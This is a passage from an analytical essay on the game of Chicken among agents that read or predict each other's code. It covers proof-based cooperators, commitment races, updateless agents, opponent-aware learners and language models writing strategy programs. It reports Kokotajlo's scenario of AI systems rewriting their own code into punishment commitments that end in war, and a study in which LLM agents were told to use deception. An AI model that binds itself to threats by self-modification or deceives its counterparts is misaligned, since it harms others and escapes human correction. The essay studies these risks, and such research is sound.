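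If DUPOC searches much further than *A*, it finds this proof and both swerve. Such a DUPOC gets −10 against never-swervers and 0 against everyone else. In a population with 10% never-swervers, it averages −1 while the others average −0.1, so it cannot spread.

DUPOC can keep never-swervers out if it is already common. When a share f of the population runs DUPOC and the rest run *A*, a lone never-swerver expects a payoff of 1 − 11f, which is negative if f is more than 1/11. But DUPOC and *A* earn the same when there are no never-swervers, so nothing keeps DUPOC's share above 1/11. When a never-swerver appears by accident, a DUPOC that meets it loses 9 more than an *A* would, even though the deterrent benefits both. If DUPOC's share falls below 1/11, never-swervers return and DUPOC dies out.

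Each driver loses less by refusing only some of the time, but more drivers must then take part. If each participant yields to never-swervers 90% of the time, more than ten drivers in eleven must follow this policy. Whether refusal is full or partial, the population as a whole must refuse more than one time in eleven.

A DUPOC does better if its search is much shorter than *A*'s, which is another case where the weaker predictor wins. It cannot prove that *A* will swerve, so it goes straight, and *A* swerves. It therefore gets the same payoffs as a never-swerver against both *A* and never-swervers, but gets 0 instead of −10 against its own kind. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator treats Bullies and Tough players the same way.

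Suppose that a random 10% of the settled population switches to this DUPOC, leaving 9% never-swervers and 81% *A*s. The DUPOCs now average −0.09, the *A*s −0.19 and the never-swervers −1.09. The DUPOCs keep spreading until they take over, and everyone gets 0. A newcomer would then get −10 by never swerving and −1 by running *A*, so neither could displace the DUPOCs. The transition is less attractive, because the DUPOCs exploit the *A*s during it.

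If the two programs can search for proofs of the same length, it is not known which of these cases applies. The answer depends on the open question in logic that Duclaux and colleagues link to several of their unresolved pairings.

Programs that swerve only for identical code can spread for the same reason as the short-search DUPOC, but they crash when they meet a rival version. If the population is split evenly between two versions, each driver crashes in half of her meetings and averages −5. Once one version is more common, it crashes less often and eventually drives out the other, so which version wins depends more on which came early than on which is better designed.

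None of these programs is best in every population. A reader of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* pointed out that games like this have no best player, because the best choice depends on which other players exist. Another reader attributed this to the games having several Nash equilibria, since players may aim for different ones and the right strategy depends on which one the opponent is aiming for.

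### The race to commit

So far, each driver has arrived with a fixed program, but she might instead be able to choose when to commit. She can bind herself to going straight before she looks at her opponent, or she can look first and then make the best reply. If both drivers commit blindly, they crash. If only one does, she gets 1, and the other swerves and gets −1. If both look first, suppose that they both swerve and get 0. Choosing when to commit is then another game of Chicken, with the same payoffs.

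In a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose their actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about and exploit others who will give in. Each therefore wants to commit first.

As with Brams's predictor, the outcome depends on whether an agent knows of the other's commitment when it decides, not on who acts first. The race therefore rewards deciding before thinking. A driver who studies her opponent may discover that he has committed, and then her best reply is to swerve. If she commits before studying him, nothing she would have learned can influence her, but she also can't find out whether he is a rock or has committed too. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game by taking the larger part of a pot or letting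 the pot grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents benefit as a group if they all learn more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit sooner.

#### How extra chances to commit make things worse

A small model shows how much harm the race to commit can do. Suppose two drivers have several chances to throw away their steering wheels. Each time, they decide simultaneously and then see each other's choice. If only one has committed, the other swerves, and if neither ever commits, both swerve.

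Let v be the payoff each agent expects if both wait, and p the probability that the other agent commits now. The expected payoff is 1 − 11p from committing and −p + (1 − p)v from waiting. These are equal when p = (1 − v) / (10 − v). After the last chance to commit, v is 0, so we can work backwards from there.

| Number of chances | Probability that each commits at the first chance | Meetings that end in a crash | Average payoff |
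|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 13.3% | 4.6% | −0.46 |
| 10 | 16% | 7.6% | −0.76 |
| Unlimited | 18.2% | 10% | −1 |

With one chance to commit, the game is ordinary Chicken. Each extra chance makes both drivers more willing to commit now, because if one waits, the other may commit next time. As the number of chances grows, the average payoff approaches −1, which each driver could have had by giving way.

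Rocks make committing blindly less attractive. In the version with one chance, never-swervers of all kinds make up 10% of the population when it settles. If 4% of drivers are rocks, another 6% commit blindly. If more than 10% are rocks, a driver does better by looking first.

#### Updateless agents

The temptation to commit early is strongest for an updateless agent, which tries to choose its policy before it learns anything. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a meeting between two such agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision", because each wants to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own and to settle its policy before the other does.

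The essay adds that the two aims conflict. A policy is harder to choose than a move, and a policy for dealing with other policies is harder still, as on Philipps's ladder of rules. But an agent that wants others to take its policy as given has to choose it quickly, and in a way simple enough for them to predict.

Each agent also has to guess what the other believed before learning anything. People often have similar beliefs because they have lived in the same world and learned from it. Two agents who deliberately ignore what they have learned lose this common ground.

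#### Would intelligent agents really do this?

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Neither intends to exploit anyone, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain, so they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

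He argues that even intelligent agents might not see the danger in time, because the pressure to be first makes them commit while they still understand little. At that moment they may be less wise than the people who worry about them. He also argues that AIs may differ from people, who seldom carry out devastating threats, because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He is not certain, though, that commitment races are a big problem.

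The argument is convincing for agents who always make the best reply to a commitment. It is weaker if many agents use partial refusal, since an opponent who expects this has no reason to race to commit first. But the race encourages agents to commit before they learn what to expect.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent could resist influence by committing before it simulated the other side. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that if two sides' commitments conflict only slightly, the proposal can stop the conflict from escalating into a disaster. In Chicken, however, two drivers still crash if both commit to going straight before simulating each other.

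### Learning agents that anticipate each other

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that agents need to learn, from real or imagined rounds, which equilibrium they are in. Hutter tested Chicken with pairs of learning agents that can predict each other's moves and anticipate how the other will learn. In his version, a driver who goes straight against a swerver gets 40, each driver gets 30 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets 0, and each gets −30 in a crash.

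Each agent begins with a nearly random policy. After every round, it changes the policy slightly in the direction that would raise its expected payoff. An ordinary learner calculates this direction as if the opponent's policy were fixed. When two ordinary learners play each other in Hutter's experiments, one always ends up going straight and the other always swerves, for an average payoff of 20. Small differences in their starting policies determine which one goes straight.

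Hutter also used LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA learner calculates how the opponent is about to change its policy and takes account of how its own changes would alter the opponent's next change. It can therefore go straight more often to teach the opponent to swerve. A setting, which we call its *look-ahead*, determines how large a change it expects from the opponent.

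Hutter ran each pairing 100 times, with 1,000 learning steps per run. The table gives average payoffs in the final game.

| Look-ahead settings | Payoff with the shorter look-ahead | Payoff with the longer look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 9.8 | 33.0 |
| 1 and 10 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 and 10 | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 and 30 | 9.8 | 29.4 |

Looking further ahead helps a learner at first, then hurts it badly. Hutter explains that a learner with a very long look-ahead assumes its opponent will keep changing in the same direction, which is unrealistic that far ahead. A look-ahead of 3 does best of the four settings, so someone choosing a learner to play for her would pick it. But if both sides pick it, they average 21.2, compared with 22.5 in the game's mixed equilibrium and 30 if both swerve.

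Some learners did much worse. When Hutter used a simplified version of the LOLA calculation with a long look-ahead, both agents learned to go straight. Each was losing 30 and would have gained by swerving more often. But each predicted that the other was about to start swerving to avoid the same loss. Going straight would be the better reply to that, so both kept going straight. The same thing happened with SOS, a method designed to prevent this kind of overconfidence.

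The same framework worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two LOLA learners with a look-ahead of 3 averaged 29.8, where full mutual cooperation would earn 30, and a longer look-ahead gave neither side an advantage. Hutter turned this game into Chicken by changing only the payoff for mutual defection, from 10 to −30, which is good evidence that the difficulty comes from Chicken and not from the learning method. He also found more mutual swerving when the agents played Chicken repeatedly than when they predicted each other in a single game.

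*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes a related problem with a method in which a learner models its opponent as modeling the learner in turn. In Chicken, the method converges to one of the pure equilibria.

### Language models that write programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs that respond to each other's code. It used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players gather coloured coins on a grid. Players gain one point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

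The researchers first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

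This skill would be useful in Chicken but could also be dangerous. An opponent who knows that a driver acts on her predictions should go straight if her accuracy is above 5/6, and both accuracies are just above that threshold. She would then average between −2.1 and −2.4. In practice, she would need to predict how the program treats her, which is harder than predicting how it treats an opponent that always cooperates. More recent models may be more accurate.

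In the second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each agent submitted a new program ten times and could study its opponent's previous program before each submission. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

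The deceptive agents gained little over their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the others. Early programs relied heavily on reading the opponent's code, but later submissions did so much less. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to model evolution, agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on where it started.

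There is little reason to expect the same results in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a defector improves a program's own payoff, but in Chicken the only way to punish an opponent for going straight is to crash.

### Does greater transparency help?

Duclaux and colleagues studied evolution among eight programs in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation. DUPOC always survived, usually alongside programs that cooperate more readily.

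The researchers then varied transparency, the amount of information each program had about its opponent, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 involved mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

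We can check how far this applies to Chicken, because the programs do not refer to payoffs. They would make the same moves in Chicken, with swerving as cooperation. Suppose that all eight are equally common, and use the same assumption that the researchers made about two unresolved pairings. The average payoffs are then:

| Program | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 1.88 | −2.13 |
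| Always cooperates (swerves) | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| Always defects (goes straight) | 0.75 | −7.25 |

DUPOC has the highest average of the eight programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only the fifth highest in Chicken, where the program that always swerves comes first. A population of only DUPOCs would still be stable against the other seven programs, because none of them gets more than 0 against DUPOC. But a mixed population initially favours other programs, so it might evolve differently.

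Transparency also has less room to improve outcomes in Chicken. Without any information, populations in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, whereas drivers in Chicken settle into the mixed equilibrium, in which both usually swerve. Partial information could even make outcomes worse if drivers followed the rule from these experiments and went straight whenever they were unsure, because two unsure drivers would crash.
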